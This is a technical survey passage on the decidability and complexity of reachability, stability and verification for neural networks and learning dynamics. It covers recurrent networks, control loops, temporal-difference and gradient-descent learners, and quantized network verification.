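Undecidability also depends on the function σ. If every unit outputs only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states and reachability is decidable. Without σ the network is linear, and Siegelmann reports that researchers believed the halting question was decidable in that case but had no proof. The saturated linear function has a linear stretch between two flat ones, and this combination is enough for undecidability.

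### A frozen controller in a loop

Unlike a recurrent network, a feedforward network has no memory of its own, but it can still take part in an unbounded computation if it acts on a system that stores information. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, analyse loops between a *feedforward* network, whose signals pass through its layers once and which stores nothing between inputs, and a *plant*, the control engineer's word for the system under control. The network takes the plant's state x as input and returns a control signal u = N(x), and the plant then moves to the state P(x, u). A trained learner with frozen parameters forms the same closed loop with its environment.

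Other researchers had already shown that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore chose the simplest plant they could, P(x, u) = u, which only stores the network's last output and returns it as the next input. The plant's state is the configuration of a two-counter machine, with current line p and counters c₀ and c₁, and the network computes one step of the machine.

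The hidden units compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Unlike σ, ReLU has no upper limit, so an activation can be an arbitrarily large integer. The network can therefore count with integer weights, which a saturated network can't do.

The network contains a small circuit, or gadget, for every line of the program except the halt line. The gadget for line ℓ uses a signal a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. Let h = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1), which is 0 if p < ℓ, 1 if p = ℓ and at least 2 if p > ℓ. Then a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

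Suppose line ℓ is "if the first counter is zero go to line j, otherwise go to the next line". Its gadget can compute z = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is zero. It leaves both counters alone and returns the line number

p′ = p + a + (j − ℓ − 1)·z.

If another line is active, a and z are both 0, so p′ = p. If line ℓ is active, p′ = ℓ + 1 when the counter is above zero, and p′ = ℓ + 1 + (j − ℓ − 1) = j when the counter is zero. The gadgets for raising and lowering a counter are simpler. For example, the gadget that lowers the first counter replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a).

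All g gadgets run side by side. One returns the next configuration, and the other g − 1 return their input unchanged. The output layer adds the results and subtracts g − 1 copies of the input. For example, suppose line 0 of a program raises the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 halts. In the state (1, 1, 0), the first gadget returns (1, 1, 0) and the second returns (0, 1, 0). Their sum is (1, 2, 0), and subtracting one copy of the input leaves (0, 1, 0), the correct next configuration. On the halt line, every gadget returns its input, so the state doesn't change.

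The loop reaches the halt line if and only if the machine halts, so reachability is undecidable. The network needs three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers regardless of program length, because extra lines only make the layers wider. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the loop runs seven times per machine step and the plant stores the intermediate results.

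Freezing a learner's parameters is therefore not enough to make reachability decidable. The difficulty comes from running the network repeatedly. For a single pass through a ReLU network, the corresponding question is NP-complete and so decidable, a result that Schilling and Zimmermann credit to Guy Katz and colleagues. The proof also assumes that the plant can store arbitrarily large numbers, which is a strong assumption for a real plant. Since the proof constructs its networks by hand, it does not estimate how often training produces a controller that is hard to analyse.

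With a single starting state, running the loop confirms every "yes", but engineers usually want to cover a region of infinitely many starting states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that a program can still confirm every "yes" if a finite automaton that reads the digits of real numbers can describe the plant. Such plants include systems that switch between linear modes, like some models of adaptive cruise control.

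### Whether the system settles

People who train networks usually ask whether the process settles, a separate question from whether it ever enters a bad state. Siegelmann and Sontag conclude that no algorithm can decide whether a saturated network ever reaches an equilibrium from a given starting state. An equilibrium is a state that the update leaves unchanged.

The proof requires a network that comes to rest exactly when the machine halts. We can build one by making the machine's halting state leave everything unchanged and adding a unit y with the update y′ = σ(1 − y − h), where h is the halting unit. While h is 0, y flips between 0 and 1, so the network can't be at rest, but once h is 1, y goes to 0 and stays there. For these networks, this provides the link between halting and equilibrium that was missing from Andrade and colleagues' argument about learning in games.

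A designer may want a stronger guarantee, that the system settles from every starting state. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study systems of the form x′ = σ(Ax), where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and σ now cuts values off at −1 and 1. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every A, whether all starting states converge to 0. Global stability, which usually also requires small disturbances near 0 to remain small, is undecidable too. So is whether every starting state reaches 0 exactly, and whether they all do so within some shared number of steps.

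Proving this takes more than simulating a Turing machine. A machine may halt from its usual starting configuration but run forever from another that it would never reach, and the system then fails to settle from the state that encodes that other configuration. Many states encode no configuration, and the system has to settle from those too. Blondel and colleagues therefore start from Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every configuration. They then needed a stricter kind of simulation to control how the system behaves from states that encode no configuration.

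Global stability is at least semi-decidable. A program first checks that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, so the system would converge without σ's cutoff. It then computes where the whole cube of states with coordinates from −1 to 1 can be after each step. If the entire image lies strictly inside the cube after some number of steps, σ has no further effect and every state converges. This eventually happens for every stable system. A designer who hopes for stability is therefore in a better position than one who hopes that a bad state is unreachable.

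No general formula gives the waiting time, though. If a linear system with n variables and no σ takes every state to 0 after some fixed number of steps, n steps are enough. Blondel and colleagues show that with σ, for infinitely many n, there is a system that takes every state to 0 after some fixed number of steps but needs more than 2ⁿ steps for at least one state. The same holds with any computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ.

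Some saturated linear systems are unstable but have no repeating cycle away from 0, so searching for cycles does not settle whether a system is stable either. A program can confirm that such a cycle exists by trying each cycle length in turn and solving the equations. If every unstable system had one, running this search alongside the test for stability would always determine whether a system is stable, which no program can do.

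These systems can arise in training. Suppose a learner with parameter vector x has the loss ½xᵀHx, where H is a symmetric matrix. It moves against the gradient Hx with learning rate η, then clips each parameter to the range from −1 to 1. If σ denotes the clipping and I the identity matrix, the update is x′ = σ(x − ηHx) = σ(Ax), with A = I − ηH. This A is symmetric, and Blondel and colleagues prove that stability is decidable for symmetric matrices. If instead n learners each adjust one parameter to reduce their own quadratic loss, A can be any square matrix, because two learners need not affect each other equally. No algorithm can then decide in every case whether all the learners settle at 0 from every start.

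## When learning itself does the computing

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks compute with fixed weights, and their activations hold the tape. A learner changes its weights, but only as its update rule allows, and researchers design such rules to reduce errors, not to operate stacks or counters. It is easy to write an artificial update rule that carries out machine steps, but less obvious whether the rules already used for learning, or rules close to them, can do the same.

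### Counters made of synapses

Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, showed how to simulate any two-counter machine with a recurrent network that keeps both counters in its weights. The weights follow a version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule from neuroscience. Under this rule, a connection grows stronger if the sending cell fires one step before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires one step after. For a weight a that serves as a counter, the rule is:

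- if the sending cell fires first, a′ = a + (1 − a)/2;
- if the receiving cell fires first, a′ = a − (1 − a), or 0 if that is negative;
- otherwise, a′ = a.

A weight that starts at 0 therefore moves up and down the sequence 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, and the weight 1 − 2^(−n) represents the counter value n. Each upward step halves the distance to 1, and each downward step doubles it. A counter at 3 has the weight 7/8, and one downward step takes it to 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. The upward step is the same as the valve learner's running average with a reward of 1. The downward step is less usual, and Cabessa describes the rule as an adaptation of a classical one. A third weight stores the machine's current state. It follows a more conventional version of the rule, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount within fixed bounds, so it can take only finitely many values.

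The rest of the network makes the right cells fire in the right order. A detection module of four cells recognises one combination of machine state, input symbol (0, 1 or none) and counter readings (zero or not), and triggers the changes that the machine's table specifies. A machine with n states and two counters needs the following numbers of cells.

| Part of the network | Cells |
|---|---|
| Input storage and clock | 31 |
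| Input transmission | 12 |
| Machine state | 6n − 4 |
| Two counters | 24 |
| Detection modules | at most 48n |

For a machine with n states, the network has at most 54n + 63 cells, or 603 when n is ten. An external clock signal starts each machine step at regular intervals of at least 17 + 3(n − 1) updates, so every step takes the same number of updates. Cabessa ran the network for a machine that accepts words made of some number of zeros, then equally many ones, then equally many zeros. On the input 001100, both counter weights rise from 0 to 3/4 as the network reads the first two zeros.

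Even reading a counter changes its weight. If the counter is above zero, the test raises the weight by one step and then lowers it again, a fluctuation that Cabessa calls unavoidable. The state weight also passes through intermediate values, such as those for states 2, 3 and 4 when it changes from state 1 to state 5. A reduction from the halting problem therefore has to include the clock in its target, which the network reaches if the state weight has the halting value when a clock signal arrives. Otherwise, passing through the halting value on the way to another state could count as a halt.

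The network stores its input word in a cell's activation, using the base-4 code, and not in a weight. But when a machine starts with no input, the two counter weights are the only unbounded memory, and halting is undecidable even for such machines. Freezing the weights would leave the network with finitely many states. Exact arithmetic is also essential. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, each counter works only up to 53. The next upward step rounds the weight to exactly 1, and no later step can move it because its distance to 1 is then zero.

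A learner with a computable update rule cannot compute more than a Turing machine. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that networks with "evolving" weights can decide everything in P/poly in polynomial time, even if each weight has only two possible values. However, these weights follow a sequence given in advance, not a rule that the network applies. The extra power comes from the sequence, which can contain answers that no program could compute, as can the digits of a real weight.

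### A temporal-difference learner with two stacks

Temporal-difference learning is one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In the simplest linear version, each state has a number φ, called its feature, and its estimated value is wφ. After a transition from a state with feature φ to a state with feature φ′, with reward r, the learner replaces w with

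w′ = w + α(r + γwφ′ − wφ)φ,

where α is the step size. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate, made up of the reward and the discounted value of the next state, and the old estimate wφ.

The following example is an original illustration, not a published result. It uses this rule unchanged, with α = 3/4 and γ = 1/2, to operate a stack in the base-4 code. Every update of w starts from a state with feature 1. If the next state has feature 0, the rule becomes w′ = w/4 + 3r/4. If the next state has feature 10, the rule becomes w′ = 4w + 3r/4. Four kinds of transition are then enough to operate the stack.

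| Stack operation | Next feature φ′ | Reward r | New weight w′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 0 | 0 | 1/3 | w/4 + 1/4 |
| Push 1 | 0 | 1 | w/4 + 3/4 |
| Pop 0 | 10 | −4/3 | 4w − 1 |
| Pop 1 | 10 | −4 | 4w − 3 |

Suppose w is 55/64, the code of the stack 1, 0, 1. On the transition that pops a 1, the bracket is −4 + 275/64 − 55/64 = −9/16. Adding three quarters of this, −27/64, to w gives 7/16, the code of 0, 1. On the transition that pushes a 1, the bracket is 1 − 7/16 = 9/16, and adding three quarters of this, 27/64, returns the weight to 55/64. Any discount factor γ above zero works if the feature φ′, here 10, is chosen so that γφ′ = 5.

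Representing a tape takes two stacks, so the learner has two weights and each state has two features. The estimated value of a state is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, and the update multiplies the bracketed term by φ₁ for w₁ and by φ₂ for w₂. A transition from features (1, 0) to (0, 0) or (10, 0) therefore changes only w₁, and a transition that starts from (0, 0) changes neither weight.

The learner's choice of action reveals the top of a stack. Suppose the learner is in a state with features (0, 0) and can predict the outcome of each of two actions. The first gives no reward and leads to a state with features (1, 0), so its estimated value is γw₁ = w₁/2. The second gives a reward of 1/4 and leads to a state with features (0, 0). A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the higher estimate, takes the first exactly when w₁ is above 1/2, which means that the top symbol is 1. If the reward is 1/16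 instead, the choice depends on whether w₁ is above 1/8, which shows whether the stack is empty.

The finite environment stores the machine's internal state, offers the learner these choices, and uses the learner's actions and the machine's table to select the next transitions. For example, to replace a scanned 1 with a 0 and move right, it supplies the transition that pops a 1 from the right stack and then the one that pushes a 0 onto the left stack. If squares beyond the end of a stack count as zeros, four choices and at most four transitions complete any machine step.

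All three premises of the reduction hold, so no algorithm can decide, for every finite environment of this kind and every pair of starting weights, whether the environment ever enters its halting state. If the machine is universal, this problem is undecidable even for a single fixed environment, where only the starting weights vary. If the two weights were frozen, the whole loop would have finitely many states. Two weights are needed because, with only one and these four kinds of transition, the loop is a machine with one pushdown store, for which halting is decidable.

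The example assumes exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds 55/64 to 0.9, the top symbol is still 1, but popping it gives 0.6 instead of 7/16, so the learner reads the next symbol as 1 instead of 0.

The learner must also receive isolated transitions rather than consecutive ones. In an ordinary run, the agent's next step would leave the state with feature 10 and trigger another update. If that step led to a state with feature 0, the update would multiply w by −74 and ruin the encoding. Learners that train from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, do update on isolated transitions, but they usually draw them at random. The least realistic part of this construction is that the environment has to select them.

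Popping works because the update multiplies w by 4. The new estimate r + γwφ′ contains w, so increasing w can raise the new estimate by more than it raises the old one. The same effect explains the standard examples in which temporal-difference learning diverges. If a learner trains repeatedly on one transition from feature 1 to feature 2 with no reward, each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). If γ is above 1/2 and w does not start at 0, w grows without limit. Conditions that guarantee convergence rule out such growth, so they might restore decidability.

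Plain gradient descent on a squared error cannot pop a stack in this way. With feature 1 and a fixed target y, the loss ½(w − y)² gives the update w′ = (1 − α)w + αy. With α = 3/4 and the targets 1/3 and 1, this pushes the two symbols exactly as before. But for any step size between 0 and 2, the update brings different weights closer together, whereas popping has to move them apart. The old symbols remain in the digits of w, but each update moves them further down. A policy that reads only the top symbol never reads them again, so it acts as if the learner had stored only the latest symbol.

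### A game that runs a universal machine

In the temporal-difference example, a finite environment still directs the learner. Andrade and colleagues need only a fixed table of payoffs. In their setting, a learner plays a game with m actions against a copy of itself. It plays action i with probability xᵢ, and A is the table of payoffs. The expected payoff of action i is (Ax)ᵢ, and the average over all actions is xᵀAx. The replicator dynamic changes the probabilities at the rate

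dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),

so an action becomes more likely while it earns more than the average. The two copies start with the same probabilities and stay identical, so one list of probabilities describes both.

The proof that this dynamic can simulate a universal Turing machine is a chain of translations, several of them from earlier work:

1. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu wrote a machine's configuration as three whole numbers, one for the internal state and one for the tape on each side of the head. They then found polynomial differential equations that carry out the machine's steps.
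2. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, who were studying the flow of fluids, transferred these equations to the surface of a sphere. The result has 18 variables x₁, …, x₁₈ and polynomials pᵢ of degree 58.
3. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the space around the sphere by setting dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(1 − |x|²) + pᵢ(x). On the sphere, |x|² is 1 and the added term vanishes. Elsewhere, the squared length ρ obeys dρ/dt = 2ρ(1 − ρ), so from any start except the origin the system approaches the sphere. Adding a large enough constant to each variable then keeps all of them positive.
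4. With positive variables, the equations are a case of the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, a family that includes a classic model of predators and prey. An earlier theorem by the same three researchers embeds any such system exactly in the replicator dynamic of some game. The game needs one more action than the number of different products of variables in the equations.

The last step also bounds how large the game needs to be. Polynomials of degree 58 in 18 variables contain at most (76 choose 18) different products, so a game with about 1.25 × 10^17 actions is large enough. Andrade and colleagues consider this bound loose, because they count the products crudely and the polynomials may not have the lowest possible degree.

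The replicator dynamic is a *no-regret* method: in the long run, the learner's average payoff is at least as good as that of the best fixed action. This guarantee holds in every game, including the one that simulates a universal machine. Proving that a learner performs well on average is therefore not enough to determine which states it will reach.

The discrete version, multiplicative weights, multiplies each action's weight by e^(η · payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its path can drift away from the continuous version's path, so Andrade and colleagues prove the discrete result only for machines with a known limit on their running time.

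Even the limited result needs a sharper bound on the error of a single step than the one they state, 1 − e^(−2η), which is about 2η when η is small. A run of length T takes T/η steps, so errors of that size could add up to about 2T, which does not shrink with η. Their appendix also gives a bound of order η² on the error that one step causes in the accumulated payoffs. With that bound, the total error shrinks in proportion to η, as the theorem requires.

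Whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine still appears to be open. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) works mostly in discrete time and describes the theories of discrete and continuous dynamics as surprisingly parallel. Even so, a particular simulation does not automatically carry over from one to the other, because the errors from each step must stay under control forever. Andrade and colleagues suggest building a machine directly from discrete updates instead of approximating a continuous one.

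They also ran 10,000 steps of multiplicative weights on a game that imitates the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. Despite a fairly large step size, the discrete algorithm kept the intricate pattern of the continuous one. In other experiments they cite, chaos was typical in games with many players. Chaos makes long-range prediction difficult, but it does not imply that a system can simulate a Turing machine.

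### Training by gradient descent as a computer

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can also simulate a Turing machine step by step if the machine's tape has a limited length. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs a loss function with one coordinate for every configuration of such a machine. The point where a configuration's coordinate is 1 and all others are 0 represents that configuration, and a gradient step moves from there to the point for the next configuration. The loss function is in effect a table of the machine's steps, and for a two-symbol machine with five states and 100 squares of tape, it needs 5 · 100 · 2^100 coordinates, or about 6 × 10^32.

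*On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gives a far more efficient construction. For any algorithm that learns an unknown yes-or-no function of n bits from examples in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network that learns the function almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent. Each update uses the gradient for a single labelled example. The network needs suitable starting weights, which a program can compute in polynomial time without knowing the function or the data.

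One part of the network carries out the algorithm's calculations, and training must not change its weights. Its units use an activation function that is constant over certain ranges, and the construction keeps their inputs within those ranges. The gradient for these weights is therefore zero, so the updates do not change them.

The other part, the memory, stores each bit in the sign of a weight. Control units open or close the paths by which the gradient reaches that weight. If the paths are closed, the weight doesn't change. If a path is open and the network's output for the current example is wrong, the update multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.

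The network has to choose which bits in memory to flip before it has any information about the current example's label. It can do this because there are only two possible labels and bits flip only after a wrong output, so the calculation can assume that the label is the opposite of the network's output. Random bits added to each example supply the guesses that the method requires.

This construction does not rely on exact arithmetic, unlike the counters and stacks above. It still works with an error of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at each of its t updates, and Abbe and Sandon can modify it so that no weight ever exceeds a fixed constant. It is more robust because it stores one bit in each of many weights, instead of packing an unlimited number of bits into the digits of one weight.

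Abbe and Sandon show that one can translate any polynomial-time computation into training a neural network and then evaluating it. Reachability remains decidable in this setting because the size of the memory and the number of updates are fixed in advance, so one can find out what the trained network will do by training it. Predicting the outcome without training is harder. Abbe and Sandon describe training as P-complete in the sense that it can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Computer scientists believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel algorithm, so there is probably no general way to skip most of the training steps. Without a polynomial limit on the number of updates, questions about gradient descent can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

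The batch size also matters. Suppose the inputs are lists of 1s and −1s, and the unknown function, called a parity function, multiplies together the entries at certain hidden positions. Each labelled example gives one equation about the hidden positions, and an algorithm can solve the equations by elimination. A network trained on single examples can emulate that algorithm. If each update instead averages the gradient over all possible inputs, the average hardly depends on the hidden positions, and a small amount of noise hides what little information remains. Abbe and Sandon prove that no network of polynomial size can learn parity functions from such averaged, noisy gradients in polynomially many steps. The same holds for large enough batches of fresh examples.

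### Are the constructions too contrived?

All of these learners are contrived. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to use their network, and they suggest studying typical architectures and starting weights next. Cabessa adapted a learning rule so that it could count. The temporal-difference learner depends on an environment that selects its training data, and Andrade and colleagues admit that constructing their polynomials for a universal machine would be difficult. An engineer could reasonably object that none of this applies to learners trained for ordinary purposes.

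The objection is correct about frequency. None of the constructions gives an estimate of how often ordinary training produces a learner that is hard to analyse. Physical noise is also a good reason to doubt that real learners store unlimited information in a single number. Cabessa and Strozecki report that analog noise reduces recurrent networks to the computational power of finite automata or less. In the temporal-difference example, an error of one millionth in the weight grows to about a quarter after nine pops, which can be enough to change the symbol the policy reads.

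Some difficulties remain even with noise. Abbe and Sandon's network computes reliably despite small errors, though only for a limited time. A learner that reliably stored even a few bits forever could act as the control unit of a Turing machine whose tape is part of the environment. The environment would only have to store and return symbols.

Selected training data is also more plausible if someone other than the engineer supplies it. An attacker who could choose a temporal-difference learner's transitions and observe its actions could do what the environment does in the two-stack example. The learner's arithmetic would still have to be exact, or at least precise enough for the length of the computation.

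The objection that the two-stack learner is contrived doesn't affect the theorems either, since they concern whole classes of learners. A program that decided reachability for every linear temporal-difference learner in a finite environment, with exact arithmetic and freely chosen transitions, would have to be correct for the two-stack learner too, and no such program exists. The author of a verification tool can restrict the class, but only by a property that someone can check, which rules out "not contrived." Checkable properties include whether a learner uses 32-bit numbers and whether each of its updates brings any two weight settings closer together.

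## Finite precision gives a finite but exponentially large system

The undecidability proofs all relied on unlimited memory somewhere in the loop, but a real learner stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. If its other memory and its environment are also finite, the closed loop has finitely many joint states, so reachability is decidable, though deciding it may take a long time.

### Counting the joint states

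Suppose a learner has d parameters of b bits each, stores nothing else, and acts in an environment with |S| states. Each parameter has 2^b possible values, so the number of joint states is at most

N = |S| · 2^(bd).

In a deterministic loop with N possible joint states, any run of N + 1 states must contain a repeat. Because each state determines the next, the loop then follows the same cycle forever. If it has not entered the target within N turns, it never will. A program can therefore decide reachability by running the loop for N turns and checking whether it enters the target.

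If the valve learner rounds w to three decimal places, it has 1,001 possible weights between 0 and 1 and two valve positions, so there are 2,002 joint states. Watching it for 2,002 turns is enough to tell whether the valve ever opens, whatever the threshold. With exact arithmetic, no fixed number of turns was enough for every threshold.

For larger learners the count grows very fast.

| Learner | Bits in the learner | Joint states |
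|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters of 8 bits, 100 environment states | 80 | about 1.2 · 10^26 |
| 1,000 parameters of 16 bits, environment not counted | 16,000 | about 10^4816 |
| The same, with an optimizer that keeps two extra 16-bit values per parameter | 48,000 | about 10^14449 |

The last row is a common case, because the widely used optimizer Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, which triples the exponent.

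At a billion turns per second, 1.2 · 10^26 turns take almost four billion years. Most runs would repeat much sooner if the update map F were a random function. The first repetition would then come after about 1.25 · √N turns on average, which is less than four hours for the 10-parameter learner but about 10^2408 turns for the learner with 1,000 parameters. However, F isn't random. For example, a learner whose parameters count upwards in binary visits every setting before it repeats one.

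### Random updates and chosen data

If the updates or the environment are random, the loop is a finite *Markov chain*, in which each joint state has a fixed probability of moving to each possible successor. Let p(x) be the probability that the loop ever enters the target from joint state x. Then p(x) is 1 if x is in the target and 0 if no path leads from x to the target. For every other x, p(x) is the average of p over the successors of x, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation for each joint state, and the equations have exactly one solution.

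For example, suppose a learner has a single 2-bit weight that starts at 0. A reward of 1 raises the weight by one, a reward of 0 sets it back to 0, and at 3 the learner opens a valve. On each turn the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. With the remaining probability of 1/4, the power fails for good. Writing p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probability of ever opening the valve from each weight, we get

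- p₂ = 1/2 + p₀/4
- p₁ = p₂/2 + p₀/4
- p₀ = p₁/2 + p₀/4

and therefore p₀ = 2/9.

If someone else supplies the data and can see the whole joint state, including the parameters, the loop is a finite MDP whose actions are the supplier's choices. The highest probability the supplier can achieve satisfies the same equations, except that the largest average over the available choices replaces the average in each one. Linear programming solves these equations, and the supplier can achieve this probability by making one fixed choice for each joint state.

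In a variant of the example, the supplier chooses each turn between the rewards above and a riskier option, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 5/8 and otherwise cuts the power. Always choosing the ordinary rewards opens the valve with probability 22%, and always choosing the risky option opens it with probability 24%. The best plan is to choose the ordinary rewards at weight 0 and the risky option at weights 1 and 2, which opens the valve with probability 25/96, or about 26%. A supplier who cannot see the weight faces a POMDP instead.

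Both calculations take time polynomial in the number of joint states, and so exponential in the number of bits.

### Little memory, possibly endless time

Running a deterministic loop for N turns takes very little memory. The program stores the current joint state and a turn counter, which needs about as many bits as the state. For 1,000 parameters of 16 bits, the two together take roughly four kilobytes. The loop may have to run for 10^4816 turns, but this storage does not grow. If one turn can be computed in polynomial memory, deterministic reachability is in PSPACE.

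Deciding whether a random loop reaches the target with positive probability also takes only a modest amount of memory, using Savitch's method from 1970. The loop can get from A to B in at most 2^k turns if and only if it can get from A to some midpoint C in at most 2^(k−1) turns and from C to B in at most 2^(k−1) more. A program can try every C in turn and check each half the same way, storing only one midpoint for each level of halving. For a loop with 16,000 bits of state, that is about 16,000 levels of 16,000 bits each, or 32 megabytes.

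If most complexity theorists are right, no program can skip most of the turns for every finite system. For any problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using polynomially many squares of tape. A polynomial number of bits describes the machine's configuration, and a small Boolean circuit, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, computes the next configuration from the current one. Whether the machine accepts its input is then a reachability question about a system with a short description and exponentially many states. Complexity theorists call such systems *succinctly described*.

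Reachability in these systems is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time, so the exponential blow-up does not come just from counting to N.

This still doesn't show that learning contributes to the difficulty of deciding reachability. The circuit could be in the environment while the learner does nothing, as in the continual-learning proofs of Abel and colleagues.

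### Online gradient descent as a circuit

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, put the whole circuit into the learner's weights. Their learner is a linear classifier with a weight vector w. It receives labelled examples (x, y), where x is a vector and y is 1 or −1, and after each example it moves its weights against the gradient of that example's loss. The loss is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which belongs to a standard classifier called the soft-margin support vector machine. With step size 1, the update is

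- w′ = w + yx if y(w·x) is below 1;
- w′ = w if y(w·x) is above 1.

The environment is a fixed list of examples that the learner cycles through in the same order and cannot change. The environment's state is only a position on the list, so any computation must happen in w.

The reduction starts from C-PATH, a PSPACE-complete problem. An instance consists of a Boolean circuit C with as many outputs as inputs, and a target string s*. The problem is to decide whether applying C repeatedly, starting from the all-false string, ever produces s*. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that one can construct a list of examples from C and s* such that the learner, starting with all weights at 0, eventually has a positive first weight if and only if C eventually produces s*.

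In the weights, 1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit not yet computed. Short sequences of examples act as instructions. In the two simplest instructions, every example has the label 1 and is zero except at one position.

| Instruction | Entries of the examples | A weight of 1 becomes | A weight of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | −2, then 1 | −1, then 0 | −1, then 0 |
| Negate | 4, then −2 | 1, then −1 | 3, then 1 |

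In the first step of "reset", y(w·x) is −2 if the weight is 1, so the learner updates. If the weight is −1, y(w·x) is 2 and the learner does not update. The threshold in the hinge loss thus provides the conditional branching that a computer needs.

A NAND gate, whose output is false only if both inputs are true, uses three weights: two inputs and an output that starts at 0. One example lowers the output weight to −1. The next has the entry −2 at all three positions, so y(w·x) is −2 times the sum of the three weights. This is 6 if both inputs are false, 2 if one is true, and −2 if both are true. The learner updates only in the last case, which changes the weights from (1, 1, −1) to (−1, −1, −3). Further examples reset the inputs to 0 and raise the output weight by 2, leaving it at −1 if both inputs were true and 1 otherwise. NAND gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit. Because this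 gate erases its inputs, the list of examples first copies them to spare weights.

One pass through the list applies C once. On the first pass, the examples start by setting the inputs to false. On every pass, they evaluate the gates in order, make the first weight positive if the output is s*, copy the outputs back to the inputs, and clear the gates. If C has n inputs and m gates, including those added to detect s*, the learner needs n + m + 3 weights.

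The question about the first weight is therefore PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete for learners whose weights stay bounded and need only polynomially many bits, because a program can store the weights and a timer in polynomial space. No weight here encodes a tape in its digits. In the basic construction, the weights are whole numbers that fit in 8 bits, so rounding does not remove the hardness.

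Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the proof to learners with a bias term, to any fixed step size, to moderate weight decay, and to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and the squared loss. Deciding whether some full pass leaves the weights unchanged is just as hard, so there is probably no efficient general test for whether this kind of training settles. Yet online gradient descent has good guarantees on its average loss. In the support vector case with weight decay, these guarantees even imply that the weights approach a single point, while the computation continues in small movements around it.

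Ordinary least squares is an exception because its loss is quadratic in the weights, so each example multiplies w by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Any sequence of these updates combines into one update of the same form, and no update of that form computes NAND. By repeatedly squaring the combined matrix, a program can find the weights after τ updates on a list of T examples with on the order of T + log τ matrix multiplications. (Being able to compute the weights at any chosen time does not by itself settle whether they *ever* reach a target.) The temporal-difference learner with two stacks also had linear updates, but its actions determined which update came next, whereas a fixed list sets the order in advance.

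Some implementations of stochastic gradient descent pass over their data in a fixed order, and the theorem covers them if an adversary picks the data and the order. The proof gives no hardness result for training that reshuffles the examples before every pass, because that makes the loop random. It also gives no reason to think ordinary data would contain a NAND gate.

### Frozen networks with few bits

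A frozen network that runs in a loop can evaluate circuits too. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, formulas that Bates uses to build larger circuits. A ReLU network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can therefore compute any Boolean circuit. When the network is connected to Schilling and Zimmermann's plant, which feeds each output back as the next input, the loop applies the circuit repeatedly. Whether the loop ever reaches a given state is the C-PATH problem. Reachability for such loops was undecidable with unlimited whole numbers, but it is PSPACE-complete with a fixed number of bits.

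Engineers more often verify a single pass, checking whether any input in a given set produces an output in a bad set. Many deployed networks are *quantized*, meaning they compute with numbers of only a few bits, often 8. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas the corresponding problem with exact real numbers is NP-complete, so rounding seemed to make verification harder.

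The proof needs numbers with very many bits, though. It translates logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks, and stores whole truth tables in the bits of single numbers. A formula with 30 "for all" variables leads to numbers of about a billion bits. The description of the network stays short because it gives the number of bits as an ordinary numeral.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) identified which factors affect the complexity of verification. They compared specifications made of linear inequalities with *bit-vector* specifications, which can refer to individual bits of the input and output.

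| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the given format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given as a numeral, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given as a numeral, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given as a numeral, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, at most nondeterministic exponential time |

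Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer specifications, while Henzinger and colleagues attributed it to the quantized networks. According to the table, the jump requires both bit-vector specifications and a width given as a numeral. Neither condition applies to a network already stored in 8-bit numbers, and verifying one pass through it is just as hard as in the exact case.

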